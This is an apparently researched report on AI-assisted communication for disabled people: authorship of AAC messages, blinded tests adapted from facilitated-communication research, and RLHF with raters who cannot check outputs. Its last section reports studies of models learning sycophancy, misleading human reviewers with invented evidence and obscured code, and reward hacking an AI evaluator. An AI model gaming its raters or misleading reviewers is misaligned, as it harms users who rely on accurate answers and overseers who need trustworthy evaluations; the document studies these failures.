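The study covers one literate man who uses a full on-screen keyboard and types much faster than most AAC users. He could replace an average message in about 16 seconds, so rejecting a suggestion took him little time. Someone who needs four minutes to do the same might accept far more of the same model's suggestions, including more that don't match what they meant.

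### Do suggestions change what people say?

Experiments with other writers show that suggestions can change the content of a text as well as its style. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) summarises one by Jakesch et al. (2023), in which people wrote about whether social media was good for society. They were more likely to argue for whichever view their writing assistant favoured.

In a later study by Agarwal et al. (2025), cited by Baumler and Daumé, Indian writers with AI help described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Abdulhai et al. which found that AI writing tools shifted the meaning of people's texts towards more conventional statements. This matches the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which writers usually left AI-generated versions of their political opinions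 unchanged.

In their own experiment, Baumler and Daumé tested suggestions of one word at a time, as on a phone keyboard. They analysed stories by 414 online participants, 340 with suggestions and 74 without. Each participant continued seven openings, such as one about a new president's first 100 days. For each story, the suggestions either followed a stereotype, for example by making the president a man, or went against it.

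In some scenarios, suggestions that went against the stereotype led people to write more stories that did the same. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stereotypical stories remained more common in every scenario. Writers resist a suggestion more when it conflicts with their expectations, so a conventional one may influence them more easily.

Some participants relied heavily on the suggestions. The researchers warned anyone who used them for more than 90% of the words in a story, and 28.5% of the participants given suggestions received this warning. Paid participants may care little about an invented story, whereas AAC users are speaking for themselves and have more reason to reject a bad suggestion. But rejecting one also takes them much more effort. These experiments didn't include AAC users, so they can't show which difference matters more.

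The AAC studies provide only personal accounts of these changes, including Weinberg's sense that the model was steering him and the remark by the participant who let the software answer for her. Neither study compared what the same people said with and without suggestions.

### How to measure whether a message is right

Researchers can easily count errors when people copy a sentence. Cai and colleagues did this with their 19 phone users and found no significant difference in accuracy between SpeakFaster and the ordinary keyboard. But in a real conversation, only the user knows what the sentence should have been.

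Frisch and colleagues propose several measures that don't require an exact match. Researchers could use a language model to assess whether a message keeps the intended meaning in different words. They could record how often users edit a suggestion and how often users accept one as close enough. They could also check whether a message achieved its purpose, such as getting someone to open a window. Tests could include names and other words that are hard to predict, so that software can't score well on common phrases alone.

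Each measure is incomplete. A language model can compare two sentences, but someone must first tell it what the user meant. Editing rates have the same problem as acceptance rates, because people edit less when editing is slow. A listener's response can also mislead, since the listener may open the window even if the request sounded much ruder than the user wanted.

Frisch and colleagues also suggest that users review their own logs and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were and how much control they had. This is probably the best way to find near misses, because users can judge the messages when nobody is waiting for a reply. If a user reviews 50 suggestions she accepted and marks 12 as "not quite what I meant", 76% were right, although the acceptance rate for those 50 was 100%.

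She may not remember what she meant a week earlier, or she may have come to agree with the suggested version. Reviewing a few messages the same evening would reduce both problems. But Weinberg's self-censorship suggests that keeping a log can change what people say, so users should be able to turn the log off and delete messages.

Researchers could measure changes in content directly by switching suggestions off for randomly chosen messages and comparing those messages with the rest. A message written without suggestions isn't a perfect record of the user's intention either, because someone who types "OK" may have wanted to say more but found it too slow.

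### Making it easier to disagree

Personal models reduce the corrections users need to make, but they can repeat old habits and private facts. GenieTalk, the prototype that Waller and colleagues describe, is more limited. It saves every sentence the user speaks and offers it again when she starts to type something similar. For example, she can reuse the beginning of "I went home last night in a taxi" and add that the cat had brought in a bird.

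Waller has used GenieTalk intermittently since 2019 and felt for the first time that she was communicating with "my voice, not with someone else's text". GenieTalk suggests only whole sentences that she has already used, so it can't make up a new opinion for her. But it also can't write a sentence about something new, and an old sentence may no longer be true.

Neither approach prevents private information from appearing in front of the wrong people. Weinberg and colleagues propose several smaller models for different parts of a person's life, so that a model for work could leave out family history. Knowing when to switch models would be difficult, since Weinberg found it impractical even to mark where one conversation ended and another began.

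More varied suggestions would make it easier to find a reply with the right meaning. Three polite ways to accept an invitation are less useful than one "yes", one "no" and one "maybe". Adding more suggestions helps less, because the user has to read them all. In the SpeakFaster simulation, keystroke savings began to level off at about five suggestions.

Shorter suggestions give users more chances to change direction. According to Baumler and Daumé's summary, Dhillon et al. found that whole-paragraph AI suggestions influenced writers' opinions most. But shorter suggestions require more selections, and some people need several presses of a switch to make each one. Letting users accept part of a long suggestion, as Weinberg's app did, avoids some of these extra selections.

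Rejecting a list should take no more effort than accepting something from it. A "none of these" button would help only a little on its own. Even if it cut the time to dismiss a list from five seconds to one, someone who types 2 words a minute would still need over four minutes to write her own message. The button should lead to a quick way to fix a suggestion, such as selecting the word that is wrong or adding a keyword. The device could also offer a stored phrase such as "That's roughly what I mean", so the listener knows not to rely on the exact wording.

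### The case for speed

People who type every word may still be unable to say what they want. At 2 words a minute, someone typing throughout a ten-minute medical appointment could produce only 20 words. Preparing messages in advance helps with predictable questions, but not with an unexpected diagnosis.

Slow typing also changes what people choose to say. One participant in the humour interviews sometimes gave up on a comment because it was too long. Others let the conversation continue while they typed, then found that the moment for their comment had passed. A suggestion that is slightly too cheerful may represent these users better than a shorter message or silence.

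Under principal fidelity, how much the software should interfere depends on what the user would lose from a wrong word and from a delay, so the least interference isn't always best. In casual conversation, she may reasonably prefer a quick approximation. For a decision about treatment, the doctor can repeat her message as a question and wait for a yes or no, which she can give with a single selection.

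## Who is the author of an AI-assisted message

When a device speaks a sentence that a language model wrote, listeners usually credit the sentence to the user. They may be right, since a politician can mean every word of a speech that an aide drafted, but that depends on what the user contributed.

### What the user contributes

Suppose a doctor asks the nonspeaking woman from the office kitchen how she is getting on with her new tablets. She can contribute four things to the reply:

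- the intention, or what she wants to achieve, such as a lower dose
- the content, or what the message states, such as that she feels dizzy every morning
- the wording, such as "the room spins when I get up"
- approval, which she gives by checking the finished message and deciding to speak it

A user can supply a message's content, choose its wording or approve it, and she may do only some of these. If she types "dizzy mornings" and the model writes the sentence, the wording is the model's but the rest is hers. If the model suggests "Much better, thanks" and she selects it out of politeness, she has approved content that she didn't supply and that isn't true. Approving new content can also make it the user's own, as when Weinberg accepted a fact about a colleague's study that he hadn't planned to mention.

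The table shows who typically supplies each part.

| What the device does | Intention | Content | Wording | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks what she spells | User | User | User | User |
| Completes words | User | User | Mostly user | User |
| Expands the initials of each word | User | User | User and model | User |
| Expands keywords into a sentence | User | User and model | Mostly model | User |
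| Suggests replies to what the partner said | User, if a suggestion fits | Mostly model | Mostly model | User |
| Speaks a reply without asking her | Nobody | Model | Model | Nobody |

For systems further down the table, whether a message counts as hers depends more on her approval. That approval means little if she doesn't understand the message or can't realistically reject it, and slow typing makes rejecting it harder.

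Suggestions can also come from a person. *SmartPredict* (Fried-Oken, Jakobs and Jakobs, 2018) describes an app that lets a partner who knows the topic add words to the user's predictions, while the user decides what to say.

### The comparison with facilitated communication

In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that some uses of language models resemble facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard or letter board. Advocates believed the technique revealed literacy that nobody had noticed. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* explains that they also expected to withdraw the physical support as the person improved. But controlled tests found that the messages came from the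 helpers.

Griffiths and colleagues use casuistry, an ethical method that compares a new case with a similar one that people have already judged. In facilitated communication, the helper supplies the content and listeners credit it to the disabled person. A language model can also supply content that is credited to the disabled person if the device, a carer or a relative prompts the model. The concern about authorship that discredited facilitated communication therefore applies to these uses too.

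In one of their two demonstrations with ChatGPT, they typed only the remarks of an imaginary conversation partner, who complained about the rain and mentioned a pub crawl with a quiz on Friday. ChatGPT answered each remark as if it were the AAC user. It sympathised about the weather, said the evening sounded great and asked whether the pubs had been chosen yet. The conversation reads quite naturally, though the supposed speaker contributed nothing to it.

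Every one of ChatGPT's replies ended with a question. This helps explain why the chat seems plausible, since a question reveals little about the person asking it. But ChatGPT's enthusiasm for the pub crawl committed the user to an opinion, even though she might hate pubs.

In the other demonstration, the researchers gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City, and asked it for small talk. Its remarks included a question about the listener's favourite superhero and praise for Manchester City's recent form, which the profile hadn't mentioned.

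The profile makes the problem harder to notice, because personal details suggest that the user wrote the message. If a carer filled in the profile and wrongly assumed that the user likes football, the device will present the carer's mistake as the user's own statement. The demonstrations show that fluent, personal conversation doesn't prove that the user wrote it. They don't show how often this problem occurs with real devices, since no AAC user took part.

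### How blinded tests reveal the author

A test of facilitated communication has to separate what the user knows from what the helper knows. In a simple version, it works like this:

1. The researcher shows both people the same picture, such as a cup, and the user types its name with the helper's support. This checks that the pair can do the task when both know the answer.
2. The researcher then shows the user a key and the helper a cup, without letting either see the other's picture.
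3. The user types the name of the picture with the same support as before.
4. If the answer is "key", it came from the user's knowledge. If it is "cup", it came from the helper's.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) ran this kind of test with nine helpers and 12 people from a residential autism programme, chosen as its most competent users of the technique. When the helper and the user were shown different pictures, every correct answer named the picture the helper had seen.

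Defenders of facilitated communication objected that such experiments make people anxious, and that some users struggle to find an exact word on demand. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, designed their tests to meet these objections. They studied all 11 pupils who used the technique in two Finnish schools. A speech therapist the pupils already knew ran the sessions, the helpers closed their eyes instead of sitting behind a screen, and approximate answers counted as correct.

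The pupils typed the correct answer in 81 of 100 trials when the helpers knew it, but only three of 190 answers were even partly correct when the helpers didn't.

Some wrong answers matched what the helper had seen. In one task, pupils saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the helper saw only the word "sleeps". Several pupils typed that a girl was sleeping, and none mentioned a rabbit. In a reading task, the helper's word appeared in 35 of the 72 trials in which pupil and helper had been given different words. One boy could write his name with a pen, but he typed "gåujy" when his helper's eyes were closed. When the therapist secretly turned the keyboard face down, two pupils turned it back over. The others kept typing on the blank side, guided by their helpers.

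These results don't mean that the pupils had nothing to say. One girl typed nonsense with a helper but, on her own, correctly described a picture of a teddy bear eating honey, so the technique had hidden an ability she already had. In Communication Matters' *Book of Abstracts* (2026), from a British AAC conference, Lance McLemore, an AAC user, warns that facilitated communication also takes time away from proven methods and makes people dependent on prompts.

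Helpers usually don't know that they are writing the messages. Saloviita and colleagues cite research that attributes the typing to small unconscious movements, like those at a séance. A helper's sincere belief that the user wrote a message is therefore not evidence that the user did. A carer who writes a user's profile for an AI device could also unintentionally cause it to say things the user doesn't mean.

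The systematic review *Facilitated communication and authorship* (Schlosser and colleagues, 2014) analysed only experiments that tested who wrote the messages, and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". A second, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018), found 18 later papers, but none contained a new test of authorship. Three were interview or observation studies that hadn't first established whose words they were analysing, and the other 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The second review therefore adds little evidence of its own, but it shows that supporters had not responded to the earlier experiments with a better one.

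Some researchers still disagree. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that people who write with physical support contribute their own style. Even if they do, this wouldn't show that they supply the content, which the blinded tests examined.

### A similar test for AI

Researchers could adapt the blinded test to AI devices by keeping the conversation the same and changing what the user wants to say. The design and figures here are illustrative and don't come from a published study.

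A partner always says, "We're going to the pub on Friday. Are you coming?" Before each trial, the user privately draws one of three instruction cards: accept, decline, or ask whether the pub has a step-free entrance. She replies with her device as she normally would. A judge who hasn't seen the card reads the reply and guesses which card she drew.

By chance alone, the judge would be right a third of the time. A simple score shows how much better than chance the judge does:

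score = (share of correct guesses − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A score of 1 means the judge can always identify her intention from the message, and 0 means the judge does no better than guessing. Suppose she draws each card 30 times with each type of device.

| Device | Correct guesses out of 90 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks what she spells | 87 | 0.95 |
| Suggests replies for her to choose from | 66 | 0.60 |
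| Replies without asking her | 30 | 0 |

The pattern of errors matters as well as the score. Suppose 20 of the 24 wrong guesses in the middle row came from trials in which she was supposed to decline but said something like "I'd love to". She would have succeeded in declining in only 10 of 30 trials, although the device worked well for the other two cards. A developer could then add refusals to the suggestions and repeat the test.

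A second version would be closer to showing the helper a different picture. The user gets a card with an instruction to decline, while the device's profile describes her as someone who loves pubs. If the replies follow the profile instead of the card, whoever wrote the profile supplied the content.

However, people may care less about an intention assigned by a card than about their own plans, so they may accept a poor suggestion more readily. The test would also fail with someone who didn't understand the cards. Researchers could instead offer a user a real choice, such as between two drinks, and see whether she accepts the one the device requested. Neither version measures whether a message has the right tone.

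### Where the comparison breaks down

Griffiths and colleagues distinguish users who understand a message and consciously choose it from users who don't understand the message a device produces for them. They do not claim that every device with a language model amounts to facilitated communication.

A literate woman who reads a model's three suggestions and selects one is in a very different position from the Finnish pupils, whose helpers controlled the selection. The model controls only the options, and she can reject them all. AssistiveWare also argues that literate users can check generated text and make their own trade-offs between speed, effort and tone.

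AI also leaves better evidence of authorship than a human helper does, because a device can record which letters the user typed, which suggestions it showed and which one she chose. A helper's slight pressure on someone's wrist leaves no such record. The device's record can't show what the user meant, but it can show that she typed "no" herself or that the device spoke before she had done anything.

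The experiments on facilitated communication tested physical support, so they aren't evidence that AI devices override their users. But they are a good reason to test these devices, especially those that speak without the user's approval or serve people who can't read the suggestions. For someone who reads and edits her messages, the larger risk is a message that is close to what she means but not quite right, which she notices but doesn't have time to fix.

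### Shared meaning, suspicion and speed

People in conversation usually work out meaning together. They finish each other's sentences, or ask "Do you mean Thursday?" and wait for a nod. Researchers in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) call this co-construction, and many consider it more important than deciding who produced each word. On this view, an AI suggestion is one more contribution to a shared message.

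Griffiths and colleagues accept that partners construct meaning together, but add that everyone should understand where it came from. A listener may not know that a model guessed the words a device speaks, whereas both people know who guessed when a friend asks "Thursday?"

AI research has paid little attention to this side of communication. *Before the Technological Fix* (Ibrahim, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 papers on AI and AAC. Of these, 43 treated the design problem as a technical one, such as making prediction faster, and only 11 focused on managing a conversation or reaching a shared understanding.

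Human help can also leave users with little authorship. *Reframing Writing Instruction for AAC Users* describes students who produce written work by choosing from a few options that adults prepared. Schools accept this as support, though the students control little of the content. An AI tool that such a student directs herself could increase her authorship, even if it supplied much of the wording.

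Questions about authorship can also hurt people who write every word themselves. AssistiveWare cites Holyfield and Williams (2025) on AAC users' concern that others will judge them unfairly over authorship, and adds that many people already assume AAC users aren't the source of their own messages. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed nine American AAC users for *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*. After one man's major speeches, people had asked him how the "so called machine" knew what to say. His greatest fear about AI was that it would say things AAC users wouldn't say or strengthen this prejudice. When another man tried to sort out a problem with his bank, its staff hung up because they took him for an AI.

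This is a strong reason to test devices rather than make individual users prove that they wrote their messages. Someone who types independently has already given better evidence of authorship than most people have to provide. Researchers can run blinded tests with volunteers before a product goes on sale, so that users don't have to take one whenever a stranger doubts them.

Many people also want the speed. Gavin Clifton, a Welsh writer with cerebral palsy, uses a tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed banter. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*, he recalls building each sentence letter by letter while the conversation moved on, and says "that wasn't the authentic me". For him, timing is part of his personality, so a perfectly worded joke that arrives too late represents him worse than a generated one that arrives on time. He still takes the questions about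 consent and transparency seriously. He wants to choose the pace himself, and he prefers to work slowly when he writes songs.

Beneteau and colleagues interviewed a woman who didn't want AI because she wanted to use her "own words". In Marketplace's *How AI is helping people speak*, an AAC researcher says that speed matters to users but that longer computer-generated messages don't feel like their own voice.

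For *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller (2024) consulted members of the AAC community in a workshop at a British conference. Participants saw many possible benefits in AI, but they worried about bias and wanted users to be the genuine authors of their messages. They broadly supported a code of practice but had questions about what it should contain. A conference workshop can't show how many AAC users hold each view, but this one suggests that people can care about authorship without opposing AI.

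### What listeners should know

Beneteau and colleagues recommend making it clear to listeners which words in synthetic speech are a person's own and which are an AI's. This would help a doctor decide whether to rely on an exact phrase. It could also protect AAC users who write everything themselves, although none of the nine people interviewed was using AI to compose speech.

Any useful label has to show where the words came from. A label on the voice would not do this, because a detector for artificial speech would flag both messages the user typed and messages the AI generated.

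Labeling a message "AI-assisted" can mislead listeners, because the label could mean that the device completed the word "tomorrow" or that it invented an opinion. If every message from an AAC user carried this label, listeners might doubt all of them equally. Speaking people would not have to label a message that they read out, even if AI had helped them write it.

A general explanation would often work better. AAC users already store messages that tell new partners how they communicate, and one of these could be "I choose what I say, but my device sometimes suggests the words." In casual conversation, the user should decide whether to play it. The device could also keep a private record that they can show in a dispute.

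If a device sends a message the user hasn't approved, it should tell the listener, who would otherwise hold her responsible for a decision she didn't make. The device could honestly send "She is still typing" automatically, but "Yes, I'd love to" would present its answer as hers.

### Children who are still learning language

A literate adult can compare a suggestion with what she wants to say, but a child may not have worked that out yet. Griffiths and colleagues point out that young AAC users need extra time within a conversation to produce a message, and extra experience over months and years to form opinions worth expressing.

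In one example, a speech therapist uses a photograph to help a child tell a story. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous". The therapist then asks who was in the story. A language model could expand "nervous" into a polished account of a first day at school, but the child might have been nervous about something else. The child would also lose the chance to find the next word, and the therapist would lose evidence of what the child can say by herself.

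AssistiveWare compares a child using AI to generate sentences before she has learned vocabulary and grammar to using a calculator before learning arithmetic. She needs those same skills to check the sentences, so the less she has learned, the less her approval protects her.

AI can instead support the adult's side of the conversation. In the Communication Matters conference abstracts, Michael Clarke and colleagues describe a project based on how adults respond to children's mistakes. If a child says "I runned fast", an adult might answer, "Wow, you ran really fast," and the child may then say "I ran fast" herself. Their tool is meant to suggest such responses to the adult and guide the child to correct her own sentence. They consider general language models unsuited to this because they write fluent, complete sentences without regard for the child's level or the symbols on her device.

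Schools have to decide whether an AI-assisted exam answer is the student's own work. Another session in the abstracts proposes an "exam mode" that would block generative AI, internet searches and other outside tools. What it should block depends on what the exam tests. A tool that fixes grammar might leave a chemistry answer the student's own, but in a writing exam it would do part of the work being marked.

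### Medical consent and testimony

In a decision about surgery, the wording of a patient's message matters much less than whether the patient understands the options and has chosen one. Someone with very little movement can make that choice without writing a sentence, but others may doubt the answer.

Dan Stanton, a 38-year-old British man with cerebral palsy, communicates mainly through yes and no. When he could rely only on an inconsistent eyebrow movement, banks and other institutions questioned his capacity and demanded formal authority. According to Communication Matters' abstracts, his assistants developed a system in which different people ask him the same questions on different days, using five-point scales. Software then presents a series of options, some AI-generated, which he answers with yes or silence, and it records every step.

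Repeating the questions with different assistants reduces the risk that one of them is steering him. If he can answer yes or no with a small movement, ten answers can select one of up to 1,024 options (2¹⁰), provided that the one he wants is on the list. He must also be able to reject the whole list, because every assistant could ask the same questions and miss the same answer.

Silence is also ambiguous, since it may mean no, that he is tired, or that nobody saw him move. One safeguard would be to ask each important question in both directions, such as "Do you want the operation?" and, later, "Do you want to go without it?" A clear choice produces one yes and one silence. If his responses were random, with yes and silence equally likely, three pairs of questions would all point to the same choice only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/4)³). Someone who always said yes, or never responded, would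 not show a clear choice on any pair.

Testimony can harm someone else. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes facilitated messages in the United States that included accusations of sexual abuse, and Hemsley and colleagues list false allegations among the technique's known harms. At least 19 professional and advocacy organisations have warned against the technique. But wrongly dismissing an AAC user's words could leave a real victim without protection.

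A list of suggested replies works much like a leading question. If an investigator asks what happened and the device offers "He hit me", the witness may select it because it is nearly right, or because typing her own answer would take several minutes. During an interview, the device should switch off suggestions that add content and allow her as much time as she needs. It could still complete words she has begun, while recording what she typed. If she depends on another person to make selections, a blinded test with neutral pictures can check whether the answers reflect her knowledge or the other person's before anyone asks about the alleged crime.

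## Training and testing when the user cannot grade the output

Developers train and test AI models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. When blind people judge descriptions or deaf people judge captions, they may approve an error because they can't check it against the picture or the sound. Training on those judgements can then make the model repeat the errors they miss.

### How ratings become behaviour

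In RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers to the same request. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Whether an answer is true affects the result only if the raters can tell. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that raters may mark down a correct answer they don't understand, or reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

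Suppose a model receives a blurred photo of a box of 200 mg tablets and can give either a confident answer or a hedged one. Raters award up to two points for directness and up to three for truth. A rater holding the box knows which answer is true, but a rater who can't see the label has to guess, and gives the confident answer an 80% chance of being right and the hedged one 60%.

| | "These are 100 mg tablets." | "It looks like 200 mg, but the label is blurred." |
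|---|---|---|
| Directness | 2 | 1 |
| Truth, judged by a rater who can check | 0 | 3 |
| Truth, judged by a rater who can't | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Total from the rater who can check | 2 | 4 |
| Total from the rater who can't | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a gap in reward changes an idealised model. For two answers, their result comes to

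odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

Here e is about 2.72 and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the model starts equally likely to give either answer, and β is 1. With ratings from the person who can check, the model learns to give the hedged, correct answer 88% of the time. With ratings from the person who can't, it gives the wrong dose 83% of the time. Doubling β with the same ratings raises the rate of wrong doses to 96%.

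The effect is largest when the model was initially uncertain. If it gave the wrong dose for a sharp photo only once in 1,000 answers, the same reward gap would raise this to about once in 200. The bias therefore does the most harm on unclear photos, where a blind user most needs the model to express uncertainty.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, so training with them made models more likely to agree. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. Measuring sycophancy still requires someone who knows which beliefs are false.

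### What blind raters found plausible

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares how blind and sighted people judge the same answers. Twenty people experienced in describing images and six models wrote detailed answers to 600 questions that blind people had asked about their own photos.

Twenty blind and 20 sighted people then rated answers from the human experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. Some of the sighted raters saw the photo, and some of the blind raters heard a short description of it. Raters who saw the photo scored correctness, while everyone else scored plausibility, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct.

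Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did. They rated answers from all three sources (GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts) as highly plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. But when the researchers used an AI judge to compare the answers to all 600 questions with short reference answers, GPT-4V scored 68%, the experts 60% and Gemini 46%. A reward model trained on the plausibility ratings would have learned little about which source to imitate.

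In interviews, blind raters said that detail made an answer seem more correct and that uncertainty made them trust it less. GPT-4V and the experts often mentioned poor image quality. Gemini rarely did, so the raters trusted its brief answers, even though sighted people who saw the photos marked many of those answers wrong.

Blind raters were much better able to judge relevance. They preferred Gemini's shorter answers on this measure because GPT-4V might describe a shirt's surroundings when someone had asked only for its colour. They also tired of repeated warnings that a photo was blurry, unless the blur explained why the model couldn't answer. These are good reasons to shorten an answer, but a single overall score doesn't show whether a rater disliked the repetition or the expression of doubt, so a reward model can't learn the difference from it.

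These models are now old, so the accuracy figures say little about current apps. The difficulty of rating an unseen picture hasn't changed.

### How training can raise approval without accuracy

Huh and colleagues collected ratings but didn't train a model on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did train models, using text and computer code instead of images. Their experiment separates three kinds of reward: whether an answer is correct, whether a person thinks it is correct, and the automatic score used in place of that person's judgment during training.

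In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it twice, each time with a reward model based on a different set of human judgements. In the other task, a second model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because the human reviewers mostly relied on simple tests too. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

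| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed, but they became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing evidence or quoting selectively. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. A method that almost perfectly detected deliberately planted deception did no better than chance on these outputs.

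The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and strict time limits made the reviewers' job harder. But the reviewers at least had the passage in front of them, while a blind rater can't compare a description with the photo however long she takes.

Later work has mainly explained and extended this result. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that a small flaw in the reward can make a model jump to a different, persuasive style instead of gradually getting worse. It reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the experiment where approval rose by 9.4. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still calls the experiment the closest earlier result to its own, which suggests few researchers have repeated it directly.

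Replacing the human rater with an AI doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards based on how an AI evaluator answered questions about its solutions. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Nobody appears to have tested this on blind people's photos, but if the same holds for image descriptions, developers may need a sighted person to verify only a small share of the training answers.

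### Scalable oversight, when someone else can check

AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions, one about how to align a model using only limited human oversight and the other about how to supervise systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The paper finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

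*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares several approaches. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling uses AI evaluators to help people supervise other AI systems. Process reward models score each step of a solution. They have worked best in mathematics and programming, where software or a person can verify a step.

Debate is a poor way to check a model's reading of a blurred label. Two models could argue about whether it shows 100 or 200 mg, and a blind judge would still have to decide from their words. A sighted person holding the box can settle the question in a second. The blind user has the skill to judge the evidence but lacks access to it, so developers can solve much of the problem by finding raters who have that access.

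There are exceptions. If the photo is too blurred for anyone to read, a sighted rater needs the box, a sharper photo or the barcode. With AAC, no outsider can check a message against the user's intention, so the user has to judge it.

Sometimes a rater can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from partial judgements of this kind. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the system will match the excluded option a third of the time, so

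accuracy = 1 − 3 × share of answers that match the excluded option

If 5% match, the system is about 85% accurate. A blind person holding a can could give similar information by shaking it and ruling out soup from the sound. However, she wouldn't be excluding options at random. Touch and sound would never rule out Diet Coke when the can holds Coca-Cola, so the formula would miss that kind of error.

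### Who should judge what

Developers can ask each group to judge what it has the evidence to judge.

| Output | Who can judge accuracy | Who can judge usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | A sighted person, or a record of what the object is | The blind user |
| Caption | The speaker, or a hearing person with the recording | The deaf reader |
| AAC message | The user, who knows what she meant | The user, with the listener's help on whether it was clear |

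Sighted people can't simply replace blind users as judges of usefulness. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), eight sighted people rated walking directions for correctness and for how useful a blind person would find them. The researchers acknowledged that blind people would probably give different usefulness scores. But in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), sighted people rated descriptions before and after seeing the image, and both sets of ratings correlated with blind people's. Huh and colleagues, however, concluded that sighted people without the image were not a good substitute for blind raters.

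Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Sightation Counts*, built a dataset around this division of labour from about 5,000 diagrams in school science materials. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL 72B each described every diagram twice, once from an ordinary prompt and once after generating questions and answers about it to identify what mattered.

Thirty sighted people then judged nearly 4,000 of the descriptions, which is much less work than writing them. They scored how factual, informative, concise and varied each description was, chose the better of each pair, and picked the most useful sentence in each description. Software created extra training pairs by deleting that sentence from one copy of a description and a different sentence from another copy.

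The researchers trained two smaller models on this data. They then asked 17 teachers at schools for blind children to compare descriptions from before and after the training. Nine were sighted and could check the descriptions against the diagrams. The other eight were blind or had low vision, and judged what they could assess from the text. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the teachers' ratings improved with the training and the special prompt combined.

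| Quality | 2-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | −0.09 | 1.69 |
| Variety | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Useful as a summary | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Useful for multiple-choice questions | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Useful for open-ended questions | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.58 |

These are moderate gains from a small group of raters. The paper's introduction gives a much larger figure for usefulness, 1.67 standard deviations for the smaller model, which doesn't match its tables. For the larger model, the prompt seems to have mattered more than the training, which on its own lowered the average rating by 0.17. The ratings also don't measure whether blind pupils understood the diagrams better.

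In Sightation, blind people judged the finished descriptions, but sighted people provided the preferences for training. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) involves blind users earlier. In two rounds of studies, they responded to descriptions of street scenes and other surroundings. The researchers turned this feedback into guidelines, which sighted annotators applied to a larger dataset.

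According to *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026), blind or low-vision people have written or validated the descriptions in very few science and technology datasets. Accurate labels also take a long time to produce. For Garg and colleagues' tests of product photos, four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and labelling difficult images. Even then, they couldn't reliably record expiry dates or ingredients, two details that blind people wanted.

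### Nine behaviours to train for

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that RLHF helps explain why their app described photos well but answered follow-up questions badly, since raters may prefer a plausible guess to "I'm unsure". Their diary study didn't test this explanation, but it led them to propose nine behaviours for a good visual assistant, which developers could use as training targets. They don't give a scoring method, though software could measure parts of most of the behaviours.

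| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | What software could score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral communication | Say "a slice of pepperoni pizza", not "a delicious-looking" one | Emotional or flattering words |
| Adaptive communication | Agree early on how much detail the user wants | Whether answers keep to the agreed length |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask what the user is trying to do and focus on that | Whether it asks, but not whether it understood |
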